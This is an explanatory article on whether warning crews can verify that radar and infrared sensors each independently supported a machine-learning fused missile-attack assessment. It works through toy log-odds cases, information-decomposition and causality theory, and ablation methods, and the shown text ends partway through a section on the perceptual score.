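# Attributing a fused decision to the sensors behind it, and whether warning crews could check that radar and infrared both supported an attack assessment

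## How radar and infrared evidence becomes one attack assessment

A missile warning system uses signs of a launch from several kinds of sensor to assess whether an attack is under way, where it came from and what it will hit. In the United States, the most important sensors are satellites that detect heat and ground radars that detect objects in flight. Crews have long compared the reports from the two. Machine-learning software can instead combine the underlying data and return a single fused assessment, usually with a confidence level.

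A fused assessment does not show whether it rests on both radar and infrared evidence of an attack or on only one of them. This matters for nuclear warning because the main US safeguard against acting on a false alarm depends on knowing that two different sensors detected the same attack. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods for estimating how much each kind of input, or modality, contributed to a model's output. Radar tracks are one modality and infrared detections are another, and the estimate is called a modality attribution. No public study has applied these methods to a working missile warning system, and the evidence about their reliability comes from medicine, driving and models that pair images with text.

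### What the satellites and the radars detect

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, then coasts through space until its warheads fall back through the atmosphere. The exhaust is hot enough to stand out from orbit. The US satellites that watch for it, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), are in geosynchronous orbit, where each keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and faces the same part of the globe. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the first detection within minutes of liftoff. Once the engines stop, the satellites have far less to detect. An older constellation, the Defense Support Program, had done the same job since 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the program's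 last two satellites in September 2026 and is preparing to field a new generation.

A radar transmits radio pulses and times the echoes to measure where an object is and how fast it is moving. It works whether or not the object is hot, but it cannot reach below the horizon. A missile launched from another continent therefore has to climb and travel a long way before a radar in Greenland or Alaska can detect it. The main US early-warning radars are in Greenland, Alaska, California, Massachusetts and Britain, with another in North Dakota.

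Infrared satellites can detect a missile well before radar does, and the gap is a large part of the flight. Cortino and Murphy say an intercontinental missile would reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*, a history of the early satellites, says the first generation of northern radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, which places radar detection near the middle of the flight. The most precise public figures for infrared detection concern China. Erickson (2025) summarises a Pentagon report that says Chinese satellites can detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Combining the American and Chinese figures gives a rough timeline.

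| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Engines ignite |
| about 1.5 | An infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 3 to 4 | An alert reaches a command centre |
| about 15 | Early-warning radars detect the missile in flight |
| under 30 | Warheads arrive |

Newer radars, other flight paths and missiles launched from submarines close to the coast would change these numbers. But for a missile on the long northern route, infrared is the only evidence for about ten minutes.

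### Dual phenomenology

Engineers use "phenomenology" to mean the physical effect that a sensor relies on. Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two sensors relying on different physical effects confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. In practice, the two effects are heat from the rocket and radio echoes from the object in flight.

Published accounts differ on when the requirement applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe the requirement as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. The nearest thing to a primary source is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM),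 the command responsible for American nuclear forces, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* but warns that later rules may have replaced it. The instruction allows a single sensor site to notify command centres of what it has detected. It also grades the whole system's warning coverage by its ability to detect launches with both infrared and radar, rating each kind of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area and red if it covers less than 25 percent. This fits a system that sends the first infrared report at once but reaches full confidence only after radar confirms it. Barring any alert before minute 15 would defeat most of the satellites' purpose.

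The requirement guards against errors that differ between the two sensors. Aurora and solar glare can resemble a launch. Jet afterburners give off strong heat, and the old Defense Support Program satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. A radar has to distinguish incoming warheads from thousands of satellites and pieces of debris. Equipment and software failures have also caused false alarms. The requirement protects against these errors because their causes seldom coincide. A forest fire does not produce a radar echo on a ballistic path towards North America, nor does a sensor detect heat from Siberia because a radar processor is faulty.

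Adding more sensors of the same kind does not give this protection. The 2011 instruction also calls for "stereo" infrared coverage in regional theatres, in which two satellites observe the same area from different angles. Stereo coverage locates a missile far better than one satellite can. But both satellites rely on the same physical effect, so a large fire would register on both.

A crew has to know which sensor each detection came from to tell whether it has dual phenomenology. Two reports of an attack provide it if one came from a radar and the other from a satellite, but not if both came from satellites. The procedures that Hayes describes preserve this information, because each report is tied to its source before it is combined with the others. The SBIRS control station in Colorado issues reports of infrared events, the radar sites send their own, and a warning staff correlates them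 for the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that validates warnings of attack on North America.

### From two streams of data to one score

Correlating reports is already a kind of fusion, and computers have helped with it for decades. A learned fusion model goes further by combining the sensors with a rule that nobody wrote down. The radar track enters the model as a list of numbers for position, speed and echo strength, and the infrared detections enter as another list for brightness, direction and time. The first stages usually convert each list into a more compact one. Later stages repeatedly multiply all these numbers by weights, add them up and pass the sums through simple functions, which mixes the radar and infrared values. The last stage produces a single number, the score.

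During training, software shows the model many examples with known answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores fit the answers. Since nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack on the United States, the attack examples would have to come from test launches and simulations.

The designers choose a threshold for the score, above which the output is "attack" and below which it is "no attack". A lower threshold catches more real launches but produces more false alarms. This tradeoff predates machine learning. The 2011 instruction treats the balance between detecting launches and issuing mistaken reports as adjustable, and some mistaken reports as unavoidable. US commanders have set that balance differently for two kinds of warning. For short-range missiles in a regional war, they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, a policy called "assured warning".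 For strategic warning, which informs a president's nuclear decisions, the instruction leaves "little room for error".

Models of this type commonly express the score as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. Zero means even odds. A probability of 99 percent is odds of 99 to 1, which gives about 4.6 using the natural logarithm, and a probability of 1 percent gives about −4.6. Log-odds are convenient because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence can be added.

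Take some invented figures. Before any detection, let the odds of an attack be 1 to 1,000, which is −6.9 in log-odds. An infrared detection then arrives that is 200 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is none. It adds the logarithm of 200, or 5.3. A radar track that is 500 times as likely under an attack adds 6.2:

−6.9 + 5.3 + 6.2 = 4.6

The probability of an attack is now 99 percent. It would be about 17 percent with infrared alone and about 33 percent with radar alone. The threshold of 3 corresponds to roughly 95 percent, so the verdict "attack" needs both sensors, as dual phenomenology requires.

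Other evidence can lead to the same total, however.

| Case | Starting point | Infrared adds | Radar adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors support an attack | −6.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Radar supplies nothing useful | −6.9 | 11.5 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Radar evidence points mildly against an attack | −6.9 | 12.2 | −0.7 | 4.6 |

An officer who receives "attack, 99 percent" cannot tell these cases apart. The first is the only one in which both sensors indicated an attack. In the last, the radar was evidence against an attack, but a very strong infrared signal outweighed it.

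If a fusion model were a sum of this kind, displaying the two middle columns would solve the problem. A learned model generally has no such columns because its stages mix the inputs. The effect of a radar echo on the score can depend on how bright the infrared signal was, so there may be no separate radar term to display. Ordinary training also rewards correct scores whether or not the model uses both sensors. If infrared alone can sort most of the training examples, the model can come to rely on it almost entirely and still do well in accuracy tests.

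### Chinese research on fused missile recognition

Richter and Tom's article, which the Jamestown Foundation published in April 2026, is the fullest public statement of the concern that fusion could weaken dual phenomenology. They examine China's move towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which China could launch its missiles after detecting an attack and before the first warhead lands. China has built the infrared satellites and large phased-array radars needed for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably lacks the safeguard itself.

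Part of their evidence is technical. People at the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang published a design for recognising ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data from many sensors. Other authors with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published papers in 2017 and 2018 on AI-assisted models that fuse a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. When Chinese researchers address false alarms, they tend to look for engineering remedies, such as combining several radar scans or cataloguing the sources in space that can cause false detections by infrared satellites.

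Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A Chinese defence university praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. For planners with these priorities, waiting for radar is a serious drawback, and a model that could reduce false alarms without the wait is attractive.

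Richter and Tom grant that fusion can dampen noise or error in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up detection and response. On their account, dual phenomenology is a deliberate choice to give up some of these advantages in exchange for a second, distinct way of identifying a missile before a state crosses the nuclear threshold. They worry that fused verdicts can make it harder to trace a detection back to its sensor, and that operators short of time may accept a confident fused verdict in place of agreement between two separate systems.

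But fusion cannot make radar data arrive sooner. If the radars need about 15 minutes, a fused assessment at minute five uses only infrared data, no matter how many sensors the model can accept.

Richter and Tom say that secrecy makes it difficult to have high confidence in their judgement about China, and that research on fusion does not prove that China has no dual-phenomenology rule. Three signs would change their minds: evidence that fused outputs are only advisory, separate assessments for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. Few of these signs appear in Chinese journals at present. Some evidence does count against their judgement. A writer in the *PLA Daily* used American and Soviet false alarms to argue against automated retaliation, and Xi Jinping has joined Joe Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

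The papers show that PLA-affiliated authors want fused verdicts, but open sources do not show whether anyone in Beijing would order a retaliatory launch based on one. Missile recognition is as much a problem for missile defence as for nuclear warning, since interceptor crews must also tell warheads from decoys. A state could therefore fuse data for interception while keeping a stricter rule for retaliation. Such a rule would be secret, so its absence from technical journals is weak evidence that it does not exist.

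### American plans in 2026

Most of the public American activity concerns missile defence, which tries to shoot missiles down, rather than nuclear warning, which informs the decision to retaliate. A fused verdict needs to be more reliable for nuclear warning, where a false alarm could start a war, than for missile defence, where it can waste interceptors.

The largest defence programme is Golden Dome, which its director describes as an integrated "system of systems" for protecting the American homeland. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026) puts its cost through 2035 at about $185 billion and reports that a coalition of companies is building its command-and-control system. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reports that the programme office wants to spur AI development as it works to integrate data from missile-tracking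 satellites and automate the network that links sensors to weapons.

A smaller project comes closer to the fusion model described above. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software is meant to fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts may go to an analyst or directly into an automated process.

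Much less is public about nuclear warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing systems as semi-automated and still reliant on human operators to interpret incoming data. It also notes that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to enter strategic warning in order to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They infer this from official statements, because much of the system is classified. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, also describes AI-driven fusion across the warning radars, missile-defence radars and satellites as a goal for future systems, and reports that these sensors currently work through managed data links and handoffs.

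Nuclear warning and missile defence already share sensors. The upgraded early-warning radars in Greenland, California and Britain have both attack warning and missile-defence tracking as primary missions, and a U.S. Air Force directive assigns the infrared satellites to strategic warning, regional warning and missile defence. A fusion model that the Pentagon buys for interception could therefore be extended to nuclear warning without new sensors, using much the same data.

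Official limits on AI in this area focus on human control. STRATCOM's commander told Congress in 2025, in testimony that Hays quotes, that AI would speed up human decisions and that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the need for positive human action to carry out a launch order, but not the separation of warning sensors.

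## What it means for both sensors to have supported a verdict

The statement that both sensors supported an attack assessment can mean four different things:

- Each sensor's data moved the score towards attack.
- Each sensor was necessary, so that the verdict would have been "no attack" without its data.
- Each sensor was sufficient alone, so that its data would have produced the same verdict with the other sensor's data removed.
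- Each sensor was right, because it had detected a real attack.

Anyone who can rerun the model can check whether a sensor moved the score, whether it was necessary for the verdict and whether it was sufficient alone, but not whether the sensor was right, because that depends on whether missiles were in the air.

Dual phenomenology requires each sensor's data to be sufficient on its own to support an attack assessment. The official *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) describes "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites, that are associated with the same event. Richter and Tom write that both sources must confirm an incoming missile. A source can confirm an attack only if its own data would justify reporting one. The separate ratings for infrared and radar in the 2011 STRATCOM instruction fit this reading. However, none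 of these documents gives a numerical threshold for confirmation, and the handbook describes the second source only as helping to clarify the situation and making the assessment as credible as possible.

The worked example in the previous section met a weaker standard, which was only that the verdict needed both sensors. Neither sensor's data alone would have justified reporting an attack, so neither sensor could have confirmed a report from the other. The two standards are easy to confuse because dual phenomenology also needs both sensors, but it requires two confirmations, each a verdict on one sensor's data, before anyone treats the attack as real. A fused model applies a single threshold to the pooled evidence, so it can reach "attack" when neither sensor's data would be enough alone.

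People who rely on dual phenomenology also hope that both sensors are right. Whether two confirmations justify that hope depends on how often the sensors err together. Suppose, with invented figures, that when there is no attack each sensor produces alert-level evidence on one occasion in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both sensors do so on one occasion in a million. If a fault in shared equipment makes both do so on one occasion in 10,000, false double confirmations become about a hundred times as common. Each sensor's evidence would still be sufficient alone for the verdict on those occasions, so a test of sufficiency would not expose the fault. The US system leaves people to judge whether a warning is valid. According to the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, staff check this in voice conferences with the sensor sites, and the assessment rests partly on the NORAD commander's judgement.

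### Four cases in numbers

A toy model shows how a verdict can satisfy one of these meanings but not another. Let the log-odds of an attack be −6 before either sensor reports, which is a probability of about 1 in 400. Each sensor's evidence adds to this number, and the model issues an alert if the total is above 0, which corresponds to even odds. A real system would need a much higher threshold, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple.

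| Case | Radar adds | Infrared adds | Fused score | Radar alone | Infrared alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +8 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | +5 | +5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +16 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −6 |
| D | +12 | −2 | 4 | 6 | −8 |

All four cases produce an alert, but the sensors' roles are quite different:

| Case | Moved the score towards attack | Necessary | Sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Neither | Both |
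| B | Both | Both | Neither |
| C | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| D | Radar | Radar | Radar |

Only case A provides the dual confirmation that the warning rule requires. In case B, two suggestive but inconclusive detections together produce an alert. In case C, infrared contributes nothing, either because the satellites detected nothing informative or because the model gave their data no weight. In case D, the infrared data are evidence against an attack, but the radar data outweigh them.

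With two sensors, removing one leaves only the other, so radar is necessary exactly when infrared is not sufficient. If both are sufficient, neither is necessary. A crew that checks for confirmation by asking whether each sensor was necessary will therefore reject case A, the strongest of the four, and accept case B.

A test that removes only one sensor is also easy to misread. If an analyst removes infrared, the alert stands in case A, where infrared independently confirmed the attack, in case C, where it played no part, and in case D, where it pointed the other way. The analyst can identify case A by removing only radar in a separate test, because case A is the only one in which the alert survives both tests. The change in score also separates the three cases, since removing infrared lowers the score by 8 in case A, leaves it unchanged in case C and raises it by 2 in case D.

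Whether a sensor is sufficient depends on the starting odds and the alert threshold as well as on what it detected. If intelligence reports during a crisis raised the starting log-odds from −6 to −4, each sensor in case B would score 1 alone. Both would then be sufficient, although neither had detected anything more. With a threshold of 3, neither sensor in case A would be sufficient, since each scores 2 alone, although their fused score is still 10. A check for dual confirmation therefore has to fix the starting odds and the threshold in advance. Otherwise, weak detections could count as confirmations because an attack was already expected.

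### Comparing each sensor's verdict with the fused one

A simple rule sorts such cases without looking inside the model. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, apply it to models that answer questions about images and text. They run the model with both inputs, then with each input alone, and note which of the single-input answers match the joint one. There are four possible outcomes, given here for radar and infrared:

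| Outcome | Radar alone gives the fused verdict | Infrared alone gives the fused verdict | Toy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor would have been enough | Yes | Yes | A |
| Only radar would have been enough | Yes | No | C, D |
| Only infrared would have been enough | No | Yes | None |
| Neither sensor would have been enough | No | No | B |

Javadov and colleagues label the last outcome BOTH, meaning that the answer needed both inputs. The label would be hazardous on a warning display because an officer could easily read it as double confirmation.

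The rule compares answers rather than scores, so it treats cases C and D the same. A crew would want to tell them apart, since a satellite that detects nothing informative is less alarming than one whose data count against an attack. The rule also applies to verdicts of "no attack", where it can reveal a disagreement. If radar adds 7 and infrared subtracts 4, the fused score is −3 and the model issues no alert, but radar alone would have scored 1 and triggered an alert.

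The rule applies whether or not the verdict is correct. A false alarm that either sensor would have produced alone counts as "either would have been enough", just as a true alarm does. Javadov and colleagues chose this standard to test models' own accounts of which inputs they had relied on, and those accounts were often wrong. With their models, an experimenter can easily withhold an input by leaving the picture or the text out of the prompt. A fusion model built to receive a fixed list of radar values needs substitute values when the radar is withheld, and the choice of substitutes can change the result.

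### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, a framework from information theory, has terms for these distinctions. Information about an answer is redundant if either source alone provides it, unique if only one source does, and synergistic if it is available only from the two together. Before this framework, according to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), researchers spoke of "shared" and "private" information and defined "private" only as "not shared".

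The quantity that the framework divides up is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For radar and infrared, the parts add up as follows:

information from radar alone = redundant + unique to radar

information from infrared alone = redundant + unique to infrared

information from both = redundant + unique to radar + unique to infrared + synergistic

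The three quantities on the left can be estimated from data, but there are four unknown parts on the right. The equations therefore have no unique solution until redundancy is defined, and researchers have proposed several definitions.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) gives three clear examples of how two inputs can contribute information to an output. If the inputs are copies of each other and the output repeats them, all the information is redundant. If the output repeats one input and ignores an unrelated one, all the information is unique. If the output is 1 only when two random bits differ, all the information is synergistic, because neither bit alone gives any information about the output.

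The toy cases fit this vocabulary loosely. Support for the alert is redundant in case A and unique to radar in case C. In case B it is synergistic, since the alert appears only when the model has both sensors' data. None of these terms covers infrared's role in case D, where it makes the verdict less likely. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (Yang, Wang and Hu, 2025) allows for this. A source's information can never be negative when averaged over many cases, but it can be in a single case, when the source makes the answer in question less likely. The paper's example is a video of wind blowing, where the pictures may mislead but the sound is clear. In case D, infrared has negative information about "attack". Which sensor was misleading depends on whether there was an attack.

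The fit is loose because the amount of information a sensor supplies does not determine the verdict. The score in case B is a sum with no interaction term, and the alert depends on both sensors only because of where the threshold lies. For a single case, Yang and colleagues measure a source's information as the logarithm of how many times more probable it makes the answer. In case B, radar alone raises the probability of an attack from 0.25 percent to 27 percent, a factor of about 109, whose logarithm is 4.7. The two sensors together raise it to 98 percent, which gives 6.0. Radar alone supplies more than three quarters of the information but does not produce the alert.

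Missile warning has a better example of synergy. An infrared report gives the time and place of a launch, and a radar track can be traced back to a probable launch point. A close match between the two is strong evidence that both sensors detected the same missile, which neither sensor can provide alone. The handbook's phrase "associated with the same event" requires such a match. Dual phenomenology therefore needs two verdicts, each based on one sensor's data alone, and a comparison of the two sets of data.

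Averages over many cases are of little use to a crew. Yang and colleagues test their method on a circuit that outputs 1 if either of two random bits is 1, which resembles case A. The circuit has 0.215 units of redundant information, no unique information and 0.347 units of synergistic information. A circuit that outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, which resembles case B, has exactly the same amounts because it is the first circuit with every 0 and 1 swapped. The averages cover both outputs, and in the "either" circuit one bit can establish a 1 but both are needed to establish a 0. A decomposition averaged over a whole test set could thus be identical for a warning system in which either sensor is enough and one in which both are needed.

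Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the parts separately for each case. Their estimates, averaged over three small logic circuits, came within about 0.01 units of the exact values. The method requires a trained predictor for each source and another for both together, so anyone applying it to missile warning would first have to build a radar-only model and an infrared-only model.

Such estimates describe what the data could reveal about the right answer, but a fusion model may not use all of that information. If infrared clearly showed an attack and the model gave it no weight, the data would be redundant while the model behaved as in case C. Amit and colleagues instead analyse the model's internal representations and outputs. They object to the common practice of removing a modality and measuring the lost accuracy, because the loss does not show whether the modality was informative in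 itself or only in combination with the other. But their contribution score is each modality's share of the unique information, so it leaves out the redundant support that dual phenomenology requires. When the two sensors fully duplicate each other, neither has unique information, and the score is zero divided by zero.

### Two causes, each of them enough

Lawyers and philosophers knew of the difficulty in case A long before fusion models existed. Courts commonly test for a cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the act. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that without the cause the effect "never had existed". The test fails under overdetermination, when two causes are present and each is enough to produce the outcome on its own.

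Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match alone would burn down the whole forest, then by the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned if only one match had been dropped. If the fire needs both matches, then by the same test each arsonist caused it. An analyst who removes one sensor at a time and checks whether the verdict changes is applying the but-for test, and will find no cause in case A and two in case B.

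Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to run the test under altered circumstances. If the second arsonist had never dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, which therefore counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second match. Further conditions rule out alterations that would interfere with the process that actually led to the fire. This approach recognizes both matches as causes, but it does so whether the fire needs one match or two. The NESS test, a legal standard that Halpern (2014) compares with this approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. It has the same limitation for the present purpose.

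A later revision, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), separates the two situations by letting the test hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but not change them. The test of one match therefore can't remove the other. If either match is enough to start the fire, the cause is the pair, and each match is only part of a cause. If the fire needs both, each match is a cause by itself.

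In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

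The table applies these definitions to the toy model, where the only change considered is the removal of a sensor's evidence.

| Definition | Case A | Case B | Cases C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No cause | Each sensor | Radar |
| Test under altered circumstances | Each sensor | Each sensor | Radar |
| NESS test | Each sensor | Each sensor | Radar |
| Test with other facts fixed | The two sensors together | Each sensor | Radar |
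| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | Radar 1, infrared 0 |

Responsibility is lower in case A than in case B, although the confirmation is stronger. Chockler and Halpern point out that a low degree of responsibility can be a sign of fault tolerance, since a system is more robust when no single component is critical. Likewise, if engineers discover that one of the detections was an equipment fault, the other still supports the alert in case A, but in case B the alert has to be withdrawn. People may not see a low degree of responsibility as a sign of robustness. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that this measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did. If officers judge sensors as those participants judged people, they will give each sensor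 less credit when the two duplicate each other.

A sensor can also have a responsibility of 1/2 without being sufficient alone. If we add a third source, such as intelligence reports, and each source contributes 4 to the starting score of −6, the fused score is 6. Removing any one source leaves 2, so the alert stands. Any one source alone gives −2, which is too low to confirm an attack. Each source still has a responsibility of 1/2, as in case A. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls factors that are individually neither necessary nor sufficient a key challenge in finding the causes of complex events.

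Philosophers still disagree about how to define causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, examines twelve formal definitions and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. A warning crew does not need an agreed definition, because it can ask whether each sensor's data alone would have produced the alert, without referring to causes.

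That question also has a different answer from "which data did the model use?" Philosophers distinguish overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough and both operate, from preemption, in which each would have been enough but only one operates. In Halpern's example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats the two patterns as the archetypal cases for testing explanation methods.

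A fusion model could work like the Suzy and Billy example. Suppose it uses infrared whenever the plume is bright and radar only when it is not. On a day with a bright plume and a clear radar track, removing either sensor would not stop the alert, as in case A, although the model never used the radar data. A method that correctly reports what the model used would give radar no credit. A crew would be wrong to conclude from this that radar had not confirmed the attack, since the radar track alone would have produced an alert. But the model would have issued the same alert with the same score if the radar had detected nothing.

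## Removing one sensor and measuring what changes

Ablation is the simplest test of what a sensor contributed to a verdict. An analyst replaces one sensor's data with substitute values, called a stand-in, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Suppose a model issues an alert when its score is above 3, and it scores a set of detections at 4.6. The analyst replaces the radar track with the average radar reading from past cases, and the score falls to 1.2. Removing radar lowered the score by 3.4 and changed the verdict, so radar was necessary for the alert.

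An analyst can examine one case or average over thousands, remove one sensor or remove all the others, and test the deployed model or train a new one without the sensor. These choices can change the result by a factor of ten.

### One alert or a whole test set

Researchers have mostly reported averages. They run a model on a test set with known answers, remove one modality from every case and measure how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, write the measure for a model that takes images and text as follows:

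importance of the image = accuracy with image and text − accuracy with text alone

This average helps a developer decide whether a sensor is worth including. It is little help during a live alert, because calculating accuracy requires the right answer, which nobody knows until the warheads have had time to arrive. An average can also hide how often removing a sensor changes the verdict. Suppose that in 1,000 test cases, removing radar makes 30 correct verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts correct. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although removing radar changed 50 verdicts. A crew cannot tell from that figure whether radar decided the verdict in its own alert.

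Changes in accuracy can misstate an input's importance even when the correct answers are known. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that if a model answers a question wrongly both with image and text and with text alone, the image gets an importance of zero. The model may still have relied on the image and misread it. A false alarm can even give a sensor negative importance. If a faulty radar caused the alarm, removing its data corrects the verdict, because there are only two possible verdicts, and the radar's importance in that case is −1.

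Their other example is a model that judges whether a picture and a caption match. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, the model correctly answers that they do not match. It gives the same answer without the picture, so the picture again gets no credit. A fusion model that checks whether a radar track and an infrared detection came from the same missile would have the same problem whenever it correctly rejected an unrelated pair.

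Comparing the scores or verdicts for a single alert avoids these problems, because neither comparison requires the right answer.

A sensor's effect also varies with conditions. *MULTIAQUA* (2025) introduces a dataset from several kinds of maritime sensor and tests models on night scenes using each kind alone and every pair. Several versions of the models did better at night when the colour camera's data were missing. An average over day and night could hide the camera's harmful effect from a crew on a night watch.

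### Removing a sensor, supplying it alone, or training without it

An analyst can remove radar and keep everything else, or keep radar and remove everything else. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the two quantities exactly. The value of a set of inputs is the amount by which the best possible prediction from those inputs reduces the error, compared with always guessing the same number. For radar, this gives:

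value alone = value of radar

value when removed = value of all inputs − value of all inputs except radar

One of their examples shows how much an input's value alone can differ from its value when removed. The outcome is the product of two unrelated quantities, Z and W, plus some noise. Neither quantity predicts anything by itself, so each has a value alone of 0. Removing either makes prediction impossible, so each has a value when removed of 1. If a third input, Q, is added that has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, Z's value when removed falls from 1 to 0.19. The outcome still depends on Z, but Q can largely replace it as a predictor.

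In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a large trained model that they had adapted to predict brain scans of people watching a television series. The model received the video, the audio and a transcript. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity, which was about 0.326 with all three inputs. They then tested every combination of inputs, replacing each missing one with its average over the training data.

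| Input | Score with this input alone | Loss when this input is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.2303 | 0.0675 |
| Audio | 0.2478 | 0.0665 |
| Transcript | 0.0994 | 0.0103 |

Removing the transcript lowers the score by about 3 percent, although the transcript alone achieves about 30 percent of the full score. The loss is small because the audio contains the same words. The losses from removing each of the three inputs in turn add up to less than half of the full score, since the remaining inputs compensate for the missing one. Before Ying and colleagues adapted the model to brain data, removing the transcript lowered the score by 0.0164. Afterwards, the model obtained more of the speech from the audio, and removing the transcript lowered the score even less.

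Removal hides the support of radar and infrared in the same way in case A of the toy model. Dual phenomenology depends on what each sensor's data show by themselves, so testing each sensor alone is useful for checking it. A guide to an R package, *xplainfi* (2026), describes testing an input alone as rarely useful in practice, because it amounts to studying the association between one input and the outcome. That is a fair judgement for someone choosing inputs for a model.

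An analyst can either mask a sensor, which hides its data from the model already in use, or train a new model without it. *Loud or Silent?* (Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two for medical models. Retraining shows how good a model built for the remaining inputs can be, while masking shows what the deployed model does when an input goes missing. Ying and colleagues measured both. Removing the audio from their trained model lowered its score by 0.0665, but a model trained without audio scored only 0.0232 below its counterpart, because training had allowed it to make better use of the other inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives the same explanation for simpler models, in which a correlated input can account for some of the dropped input's signal.

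| Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove radar from the deployed model's input | Did this model's output depend on radar? |
| Give the deployed model radar alone | Would this model have reached the same verdict from radar? |
| Train a new model without radar | How much does radar add that the other sensors cannot supply? |
| Train a new model on radar alone | How good an assessment can radar data support? |

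Running the deployed model without infrared and training a separate model only on radar come closest to testing whether radar supports the attack assessment on its own, but the two procedures can disagree. If the deployed model was always trained with both sensors, it never learned to classify cases from radar alone, so it may handle strong radar evidence badly when infrared is missing. A model trained only on radar avoids this problem, but its output is a separate assessment of the radar data and does not explain how the fused model reached its own.

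### Shuffling one modality between cases

The perceptual score was an early attempt to turn ablation into a standard measure. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, used real data as the stand-in. To remove the picture from a question about a picture, they substituted the picture from another test case, chosen at random. For one case, the score is:

perceptual score = (1 if the model is right, 0 if it is wrong) − (share of shuffled inputs on which it is right)

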